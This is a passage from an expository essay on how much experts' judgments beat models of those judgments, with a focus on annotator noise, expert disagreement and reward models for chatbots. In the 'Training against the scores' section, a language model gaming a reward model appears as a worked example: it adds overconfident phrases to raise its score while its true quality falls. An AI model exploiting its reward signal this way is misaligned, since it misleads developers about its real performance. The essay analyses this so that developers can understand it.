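Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear difference between experts and novices in how much a model improved on their judgments. In the simpler analysis, the model improved on experts by 0.03 and on novices by 0.12. After correcting for measurement error and similar flaws, and using a slightly different set of studies, they found gains of 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. Only one study had compared the two groups on the same tasks. In that study, two experts and two students forecast the weather, and the models did no better than the forecasters.

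The simpler result is at least what the equation would predict. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for each group into it gives a gain of about 0.02 for experts and 0.13 for novices, mainly because a model of an expert discards more useful knowledge. (The two reviews share many studies, so this is not independent confirmation.)

Karelaia and Hogarth also asked what expertise contributes after controlling for differences between the tasks. Experts were more consistent than novices but didn't weight the cues any better. Greater consistency alone gives developers little reason to pay for experts, because a model of a novice is already perfectly consistent. But the analysis held *C* constant, which is where experts had their clearest lead, so it would have missed any expert knowledge that a weighted sum could not express.

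A model also can't improve on a judge whose ratings are unrelated to the outcome. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded nine features of each slide, and rated how severe the disease was. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, models of the pathologists did no better. But Dawes reports that a regression fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the features the pathologists had coded. The features were useful, but nobody could have learned how to weight them from the pathologists' severity ratings.

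### Weights drawn at random

The usual explanation of bootstrapping is that the model extracts the judge's policy and applies it more faithfully than the judge can. Dawes doubted this. He and Bernard Corrigan took five data sets and replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favor. They repeated this 10,000 times for each data set. They also tried weighting every cue equally, after putting the cues on a common scale. The table shows the correlation with the criterion.

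| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

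Models with random weights did about as well as models with the judges' own weights, and models with equal weights did better than both every time. So the models' success depended little on knowing precisely how much each cue matters.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated cues on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80. Giving a cue the wrong sign is much worse, since *X* + 2*Y* and *X* − 2*Y* correlate at −0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them.

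*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports a similar test on real hiring assessments. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples from two companies. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. For each sample, Yu and Kuncel drew 10,000 sets of seven random positive weights, applied each set to the candidates' seven ratings, and checked how well the totals predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

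The psychologists' overall ratings had validities of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13. Totals that used the same random weights for every candidate had average validities of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. They beat the psychologists in 77% of the draws in the first sample, where the difference was trivial, and in every draw in the other two. When Yu and Kuncel instead drew new weights for each candidate, average validity fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12, about the same as the psychologists' in the second and third samples.

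Each sample pooled the work of 23 to 30 psychologists, so some of the inconsistency may have come from psychologists weighting the seven qualities differently from one another, rather than from individual psychologists being inconsistent. The distinction matters little for preference data, because a dataset usually pools many annotators too.

All of these models had a large advantage, though, because the researchers had already chosen relevant cues and, when they drew random weights, made sure that each weight had the correct sign. A reward model has to learn for itself, from the annotators' choices, which features of an answer matter and whether they make it better or worse. Dawes thought people were needed for this part.

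### Random mistakes in preference labels

Despite that difference, a reward model is also a model of its judges. Goldberg's regressions predicted clinicians' ratings from 11 numbers, and a reward model predicts annotators' choices from the text of the answers. It should therefore be able to remove some of the annotators' noise.

Let *P* be the probability that an attentive annotator prefers answer B. Now suppose that annotators sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button, so that with probability *e* they record the opposite of what they meant. A vote for B appears in the data if the annotator prefers B and makes no slip, or prefers A and does:

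$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

If *P* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, then *P′* is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68. B has lost some of its lead but is still ahead. This holds generally, because subtracting a half from both sides gives

$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, slips don't change which answer is preferred more often, so the reward model can learn the right order even when a fifth of the labels are slips.

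However, the model needs more labels when they contain slips. In the example, slips shrink B's lead over an even split from 30 points to 18, so chance is more likely to hide it. For the lead to be twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, a developer would need about 7 labels without slips and about 27 with them. In practice, a reward model pools information from many similar pairs, so each pair doesn't need 27 labels, but the total number of labels needed rises in a similar way.

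Slips also shrink the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in the example falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The gap shrinks more when the preference is more lopsided. If 99% of attentive annotators would reject a dangerous answer, the gap should be 4.6, but a slip rate of 20% reduces it to 1.35. The reward model would still rank the dangerous answer lower, but it would greatly underestimate how strongly people reject it. That could matter when a pleasant tone can raise an answer's score enough to offset the penalty for a little danger.

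In experiments, reward models can tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though a little less clearly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. On RewardBench, the models scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 75.7% with half, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them. A random label is still right about half the time, so randomising half the labels corresponds to a slip rate of roughly 25%.

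There is a mathematical guarantee too, with a catch. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) relies on a theorem that covers any rate of random flips below one half, provided that the training penalty is symmetric. This means that the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, *K*. If the average penalty on clean labels is *L*, random flips change it to

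$$(1-e)L + e(K-L) = (1-2e)L + eK$$

The reward model that minimizes *L* also minimizes this expression, so the noise doesn't change which reward model is best. The standard Bradley-Terry penalty isn't symmetric, because the two penalties add up to 1.63 for a score gap of 1 but 2.25 for a gap of 2. Developers who use it don't get the guarantee in this form, although the noise still doesn't change the order of two answers, for the reason given above.

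### Mistakes that annotators share

The calculation assumed that annotators are equally likely to slip on every pair, which is unrealistic for mistakes that come from ignorance. Most annotators can tell that an answer is off topic. But if 70% of them choose the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, another 10,000 labels from the same kind of annotator would only make the reward model more likely to score that answer higher.

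The overall share of wrong labels can be a poor guide to their value. A crowd might mislabel 10% of ordinary pairs and 70% of pairs that depend on a drug interaction. If the interaction pairs make up 5% of the data, 13% of the crowd's labels are wrong. Hurried pharmacists might mislabel 20% of pairs of every kind, at random, so the crowd would look better in a spot check. But with enough data, most of the pharmacists' labels would be correct on every kind of pair, while most of the crowd's labels would favor the dangerous answer on pairs that depend on an interaction.

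*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how the same problem affects training. Where the chance of a wrong label is high, errors dominate the model's updates, so it learns the mistakes instead of the true preference. A reward model might still rank some interaction pairs correctly if it has learned from other medical questions to favor warnings, but the labels on the interaction pairs would train it to do the opposite.

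Many experiments on noisy preferences leave out errors that annotators share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol of swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed proportion of pairs, picked at random. The swaps are supposed to represent human labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. But more data can correct for random swaps, so success in such a test is weak evidence that a reward model could cope with annotators who all hold the same false belief.

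The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described this limit in 1965. Goldberg quotes their warning that if judges share misconceptions about the value of a piece of information, a model of those judges will also weight it wrongly.

### Choosing judges without a criterion

Goldberg meant bootstrapping for situations in which nobody knows the right answers, so developers can use the same idea even though most chatbot answers have no criterion. But they can't check whether it worked, because without a criterion they can estimate an annotator's *R*<sub>s</sub> but not *G*, *C* or *R*<sub>e</sub>.

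Selecting annotators for their consistency or their agreement with others may not find the best ones, because neither measure reliably identified the best clinicians in Goldberg's study. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Clinicians whose ratings resembled the group average had models about as accurate as that average, while the models of clinicians who differed from the group were either much better or much worse. A developer who drops annotators for disagreeing with the majority may therefore lose some of the best along with the worst.

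### More flexible models

The models in these studies were weighted sums. Reward models are more flexible, which helps in one way, because they could learn some of the knowledge that *C* measures. Robert Libby found an apparent exception to bootstrapping in 1976. He asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg then showed that the officers' advantage depended partly on a poor choice of formula. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when he rescaled them and fitted the models again, 72% of the models beat their officers.

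A reward model could learn Ganzach's pattern, in which one very high score outweighs several moderate ones, if the labels contained enough examples. Because the model processes the whole answer, it might also learn that one absurd dose ruins an otherwise careful reply.

But flexible models can also learn the noise. Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. When Goldberg fitted his 11 weights to only 33 profiles, from the clinic where the clinicians had done best, the models won 62% of comparisons, down from 100% when he used all 200. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* started from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers, and Nvidia's preference dataset has 7,118 pairs. Such a model can learn from so few examples only because of what the language model had already learned. With so many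 adjustable numbers, it can also memorise individual mistakes much more easily than a sum of 11 scales can.

### Training against the scores

The biggest difference is in how people use the finished model. Training changes a language model's answers to raise their reward model scores, whereas patients didn't change their MMPI answers to suit Goldberg's formulas. A high correlation on ordinary answers is therefore less reassuring for a reward model than it seems.

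Suppose the true value of an answer is its accuracy in points, minus 0.1 for every overconfident phrase. Annotators somewhat like these phrases, so the reward model learns to add 0.2 for each one. In the language model's initial answers, accuracy and the number of overconfident phrases are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's scores then have a correlation of 0.96 with true value, far higher than any of the clinicians or hiring experts achieved.

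Now the language model trains on those scores. Adding confident phrases is much easier than becoming more accurate, so suppose it gains 1 point of accuracy and adds 15 phrases. Its score rises by 1 + 3 = 4 points, while its true value changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The answers have got worse, but the developer sees a large improvement. The shared mistake hardly mattered while the number of phrases varied only a little, but training pushed that number far outside its original range.

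Random labeling errors don't create an incentive like this if they average out, because no feature of the text predicts them. With limited data, some won't average out. These become consistent errors in the reward model's scores, which the language model can exploit as easily as a bias the annotators share. Developers therefore have a reason to want reliable labels, even though random noise leaves the order of the answers intact.

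Fitting a reward model can therefore make up for much of the inconsistency in annotators' judgments, though this takes more labels, but it can't make up for what the annotators don't know. The language model it starts from may have been trained on text about warfarin and ibuprofen, but reward model training teaches it to predict the annotators' choices, whether or not they are right. If an expert is only more consistent than the crowd, a developer could often get the same benefit more cheaply by collecting more labels from the crowd. A pharmacist is more valuable on pairs where most other people would choose the wrong answer, even if the pharmacist is sometimes careless.

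## How much do experts agree when they rate AI answers?

The more often experts disagree, the more labels a reward model needs for random errors to cancel out. Psychiatrists and pathologists disagree even in their everyday work, where they know more about a case than an annotator does and a mistake can hurt someone. Their rate of disagreement at work is a useful baseline for their ratings of chatbot answers.

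### Agreement in everyday practice

Before the fifth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, came out in 2013, its developers tested it at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing any previous diagnosis. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report kappas for 23 diagnoses. The kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. If each clinician diagnoses depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician makes the diagnosis, the other makes it only about half the time.

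Fourteen of the 23 diagnoses reached a kappa of 0.40, which Regier and colleagues call good but which would be poor under the convention for medical measurements described earlier. Results also varied between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

Clinicians disagree about depression partly because patients often have several conditions at once. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression and a drinking problem, while another notices the same symptoms and attributes them all to PTSD, so they agree about PTSD but not about the rest. Patients may also have told the two clinicians different things, since the interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

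Pathologists disagree about breast biopsies even though a slide doesn't change between readings. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, gave 115 practising pathologists 60 slides each and compared their 6,900 diagnoses with those of a panel of three leading specialists. The pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time. They recognised 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of cases of atypia, which means abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it. When they disagreed with the panel about atypia, they usually called the slide harmless.

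The panel's diagnoses weren't certain either. Before its three members met to discuss the slides, they all agreed on only 75% of them. Elmore and colleagues included many difficult slides on purpose, so pathologists probably agree more often in ordinary work.

### Three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgments into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Suppose two physicians each give the same three chatbot answers a score out of 10 on Monday, then score them again on Friday after forgetting their first scores.

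| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dr Adams, Monday** | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **Dr Adams, Friday** | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| **Dr Baker, Monday** | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| **Dr Baker, Friday** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Level noise is a difference in overall harshness. Dr Adams averages 6 and Dr Baker averages 4.

Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases. Over the two days, Adams's average ratings for the three answers are 7, 6 and 5, while Baker's are 3, 6 and 3. Adams rates answer 1 highest and Baker rates answer 2 highest, and adjusting for Baker's harshness doesn't change that.

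Occasion noise occurs when the same judge rates the same answers differently at different times. Adams scored answer 1 three points above answer 2 on Monday, but one point below it on Friday.

If we measure variation as the sum of squared distances from the overall average of 5, level noise makes up a third of the variation in this table. Pattern noise, occasion noise and differences between the answers' average scores each make up two ninths.

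Level noise, like any constant harshness, cancels out in preference data, but pattern noise and occasion noise can both change which answer a physician prefers. Occasion noise acts like the random slips in the previous section, so repeated labels from one physician would reduce it. Repeated labels from Dr Adams would not remove pattern noise, such as Adams's liking for answer 1. Removing it takes labels from other physicians, and the result is a majority view that some of them reject.

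Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires having the same person judge the same case twice. Jackson and colleagues gave pathologists breast slides that they had diagnosed months earlier. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases, according to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. The atypia figure is barely higher than the 48% agreement with Elmore's panel. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, but much of the disagreement about atypia seems to come from individual pathologists judging the same slide differently on different occasions.

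### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most detailed study of experts rating AI answers found very low agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, wrote messages from imaginary users whose mental health problems ranged from mild to severe and were expressed in anything from vague hints to plain statements. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes. They then separately scored all 360 answers on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table gives the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score, with 5 the best score on every scale.

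| Quality | ICC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

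By the convention that Jafari and colleagues used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and none of the eight came close to that.

The scores were closer together than you might expect from the ICCs. A typical score was about half a point from the average of the three. Most of the answers were decent, so they differed little in quality, which lowers an ICC. This version of the ICC also counts level noise as disagreement, but that can't fully explain the low ICCs, because the psychiatrists' averages for active listening were fairly close and the ICC was still under 0.30.

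Experts disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues describe these two topics as the most disputed, but the average for hallucinations was also 0.60. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

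In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. C also wanted the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI, not a professional.

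C's view of disclaimers had a large effect on the scores. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. C also gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, a pattern that random error can't produce.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, and that more practice or discussion would not resolve it. They have weaker evidence for this than for the disagreement itself. On the boundaries scale, an answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. A and C may have filled this gap differently, in which case a clearer scale would have removed some of the disagreement. They might still have disagreed about whether a chatbot needs to give disclaimers at all, a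 question of values that a better scale can't settle.

The harm scores also don't fit the account of C's philosophy. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, where a 5 means no foreseeable harm. So C apparently considered the answers safer than A and B did, while thinking much less of their empathy and disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

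Three raters are too few to show whether C represents a school of psychiatry or only C's own views. None of them rated an answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be occasion noise, especially on the qualities where their averages were similar. The interviews can't rule this out, because people can explain their ratings sensibly even if they would have given different ones a week later.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) found similar levels of agreement among a larger group of raters. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 sessions in Japanese in which one language model played the counsellor and another played the client. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 for empathy, partnership, overall quality and encouraging the client to talk about change. It was only 0.03 for how well the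 counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing, probably because the simulated clients rarely resisted. The experts had no joint practice session, but the psychiatrists who practised for 90 minutes agreed about as little.

The counselling experts' ratings were still useful when averaged. Each session had eight to ten raters, and their average rating was much more reliable than any one rater's. Sessions in which the counsellor model followed structured instructions averaged 3.22 for overall quality, compared with 2.39 for the same model with minimal instructions.

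### 60,896 judgments by physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, has far more raters, and they answer narrower questions. A physician reads a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

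Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, who agreed about 77.5% of the time. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would agree 64.6% of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.36. That is somewhat higher than for diagnosing depression and slightly lower than for the physicians in *ClinAlign* who compared pairs of answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the yes-or-no labels into three parts. Differences between the 34 criteria accounted for 15.8%, because some are easier to meet than others. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

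In Kahneman's terms, the 2.4% is level noise. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it must also include real differences between answers. Even if every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference counts toward the 81.8%, because the statistical model has no separate term for the answer being rated.

We can use the rate of disagreement to roughly estimate how much of the 81.8% is noise. For yes-or-no labels, the chance that two physicians disagree about a case is twice the variance that comes from disagreement. A rate of 22.5% therefore implies a variance of about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for level noise leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise together. The remaining 22% or so of the 81.8% would be real differences that the physicians agreed about.

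Nobody can say how the 60% divides between pattern noise and occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could be 20–40% of the unexplained part, but they base this on the pathologists who reread atypia slides. A second label from the same physician would be worth having if occasion noise is large, but one from a different physician would be better if pattern noise is large.

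### Would different physicians help?

Replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would hardly change how often physicians disagree in HealthBench. Differences in leniency account for a variance of 0.0043, which adds twice that amount, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the rate of disagreement. If all 186 physicians had been equally lenient, the rate would have fallen only from 22.5% to about 21.6%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

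The 2.4% doesn't include the mistakes of physicians who are erratic but average in leniency, which are part of the 81.8%. Replacing those physicians could help more than the 2.4% implies. But pattern noise would mostly remain, because each new physician would have their own pattern.

Psychiatrist C's scores for boundaries show that one person's standards can matter a great deal. The difference may be partly because a physician deciding whether an answer meets a stated criterion has less room to apply personal standards than a psychiatrist choosing a number from 1 to 5.

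Giving physicians cases in their own specialty didn't seem to help either, since they disagreed about as often on those cases as on others. This is weak evidence, though, because the data didn't include physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess them from the cases each physician received.

Missing information made a bigger difference. For part of the data, separate groups of physicians had recorded why a question was hard to answer. The table gives the rate of disagreement for each type of question.

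| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen for back pain and doesn't say what other medicines they take. One physician may fail an answer that recommends ibuprofen without asking about blood thinners, while another may assume the user is a healthy adult and pass it. Psychiatrist B described the same problem to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

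Surprisingly, physicians didn't disagree more when there was real medical ambiguity. Perhaps they easily agree that an answer should express uncertainty when the evidence is unclear.

Developers could reduce disagreement by adding details such as the user's age and other medicines to the questions they give annotators. However, real users often leave these details out, and a chatbot needs to learn when to ask for them. The improvement might also be small, because the type of question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians may also have judged the questions with missing context on criteria that are harder to apply, which could explain some of the disagreement.

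The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about the ones in between, much as pathologists agree about invasive cancer but disagree about atypia. This pattern is partly automatic, because an answer that physicians disagree about can't have a very high or very low pass rate. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree about from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, and did only slightly better than chance. Developers would therefore struggle to identify in advance which cases need extra physicians.

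### Two groups of Chinese physicians

Physicians agreed more in a Chinese study with a similar design. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians grade 11 models' answers to 250 medical cases. Each case had 30 yes-or-no criteria, so there were 82,500 decisions to compare. Most of the 90 physicians in one group were residents still in training, while all 45 in the other were more senior.

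Zheng and colleagues found an average macro-F1 of 0.772, a measure that gives equal weight to agreement that a criterion was met and agreement that it wasn't. Because both groups marked about half of the criteria as met, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. Raw agreement was almost the same in HealthBench, but most HealthBench answers met their criteria, so more of that agreement could have been due to chance.

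The difference may come from the criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria are general, while many of those in *ClinConsensus* apply to a single case and name particular drugs, doses or test results. It is easier for a physician to check whether an answer gives a particular dose than whether it suits the user's situation. Each group also had checkers, who may have caught some careless errors.

Agreement ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Different numbers of physicians graded each model's answers, so part of this range may reflect who did the grading. Physicians often disagreed about plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to go to an emergency room. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the full test and one of the highest levels of agreement, so better answers weren't always harder to grade.

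### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it prefers the answer that a human labeller chose. Disagreement among labellers limits how high this score can go, because even a perfect model of the majority's opinion would be marked wrong whenever the test label came from someone in the minority.

Disagreement among physicians limits how often a model can match a single physician's label. Suppose two physicians disagree on 30% of pairs, as in *ClinAlign*. If every pair were equally controversial, about 82% of physicians would prefer the more popular answer in each pair, since 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 is about 30%. A model that always chose the popular answer would then match 82% of the labels. But physicians could instead be evenly divided on 60% of pairs and unanimous on the rest, which would also produce 30% disagreement. The same model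 would then match half the labels on the divided pairs and all the labels on the others, for a total of 30% + 40% = 70%. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore between 70% and 82%, or between about 77% and 87% at HealthBench's rate of disagreement. It would be higher if the test labels combined several physicians' votes.

HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas think this probably reflects disagreement among the physicians rather than a weakness of the model. They may be partly right, but a model that predicts the majority's opinion should agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other, unless every disputed case is an even split.

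Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on physicians' decisions about answers from 12 other models. It agreed with each of two groups of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, compared with an average of 0.772 between the groups. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it probably left out some of the physicians' noise. Its task may also have been easier than a typical reward model's, because it seems to have been trained on the same 250 cases it was tested on.

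Noisy test labels also make good and bad reward models look more alike. Suppose the better answer in each pair is a matter of fact, and physicians' labels are right 82% of the time, with random errors. A reward model that is right 90% of the time would match about 76% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time would match about 69%. The real difference of 10 points shrinks to between 6 and 7, which a developer with a small test set could easily miss.

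Errors that appear in both the test and training labels are worse, because they can reverse the ranking of reward models. If most crowd annotators prefer the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, a reward model that learns their preference will score higher than one that learns from pharmacists when the same crowd labels the test.

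## When do experts judge better than non-experts?

Experts who often disagree with each other may still be right more often than a crowd. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known account of when to trust them. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman had studied confident mistakes, including his own. As a young assessor in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but the assessments predicted almost nothing about how candidates did at the training school.

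### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of what they have learned from earlier cases, and an answer comes to mind. This works only if the same cues consistently accompany the same outcomes, and if the expert has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

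Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of cues the nurses were using. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

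Long-range political forecasting lacks such patterns. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

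People can't reliably tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. Their confidence often depends on how consistent the information seems, even when the information is poor. Developers therefore shouldn't choose between expert labels by asking annotators how sure they are.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared how well experts in different professions make judgments. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges and the people who select students or staff did badly. The professions that did well mostly judged things that don't change during the examination, in tasks that repeat and give feedback. The others mostly had to judge how people would behave. Shanteau thought this explained a long-running disagreement among researchers. Decision researchers had mainly studied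 experts such as clinical psychologists and found them flawed, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts such as physicists and found them impressive.

The studies that followed Meehl's book drew heavily on professions whose experts judged poorly. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas beat people when cues are weak, because a formula can detect a weak cue and use it consistently. The results from parole boards and admissions committees are therefore weaker evidence about annotators who have strong cues. Formulas also win in very regular environments, though, because people's attention lapses. An expert who loses to a formula can still beat a novice, and that comparison matters more to a developer choosing between annotators. However, extra years of experience improved clinicians' judgment very little.

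Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think skill is similarly uneven in most professions. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions. Because a job title covers so many different tasks, a developer has to look at exactly what an annotator will judge.

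### Bugs, doses, therapy and research ideas

Experts are well suited to finding bugs in programs, because computers are very regular and a programmer who suspects a bug can often run the code and find out within seconds. However, the reward model's developer can also run the code, without paying a programmer. Programmers should be more useful for finding bugs that ordinary tests miss, such as a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. But feedback on those bugs is slow, so general programming experience may not teach people to spot them.

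Checking a drug dose takes little intuition, because a pharmacist either knows the limit or looks it up. As with the warning about ibuprofen, researchers have already counted the outcomes, so it matters little whether pharmacists see how their own patients fare. The main danger is a careless mistake, which a second pharmacist would probably catch. Predicting whether a particular patient will follow the instructions is much harder and closer to what Meehl's clinicians did.

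Therapists can see at once whether a client relaxes or gets annoyed, but may never learn whether the conversation helped. Kahneman and Klein name psychotherapists among the professionals whose good short-term feedback can make them overconfident about the long term. A therapist may therefore be good at recognising what a reply is doing, such as taking the client's side in a quarrel, but bad at predicting how the client will feel in three months. A single score for the reply combines both judgments.

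Research ideas seem the hardest to learn to judge, because results take months and depend partly on how well someone carries out the idea, and researchers seldom find out how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea from either an expert or a language model, and other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing which source each idea came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average effectiveness score of 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. After the projects were finished, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The final lead for human ideas was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. Reviewers had apparently overrated ideas that sounded good.

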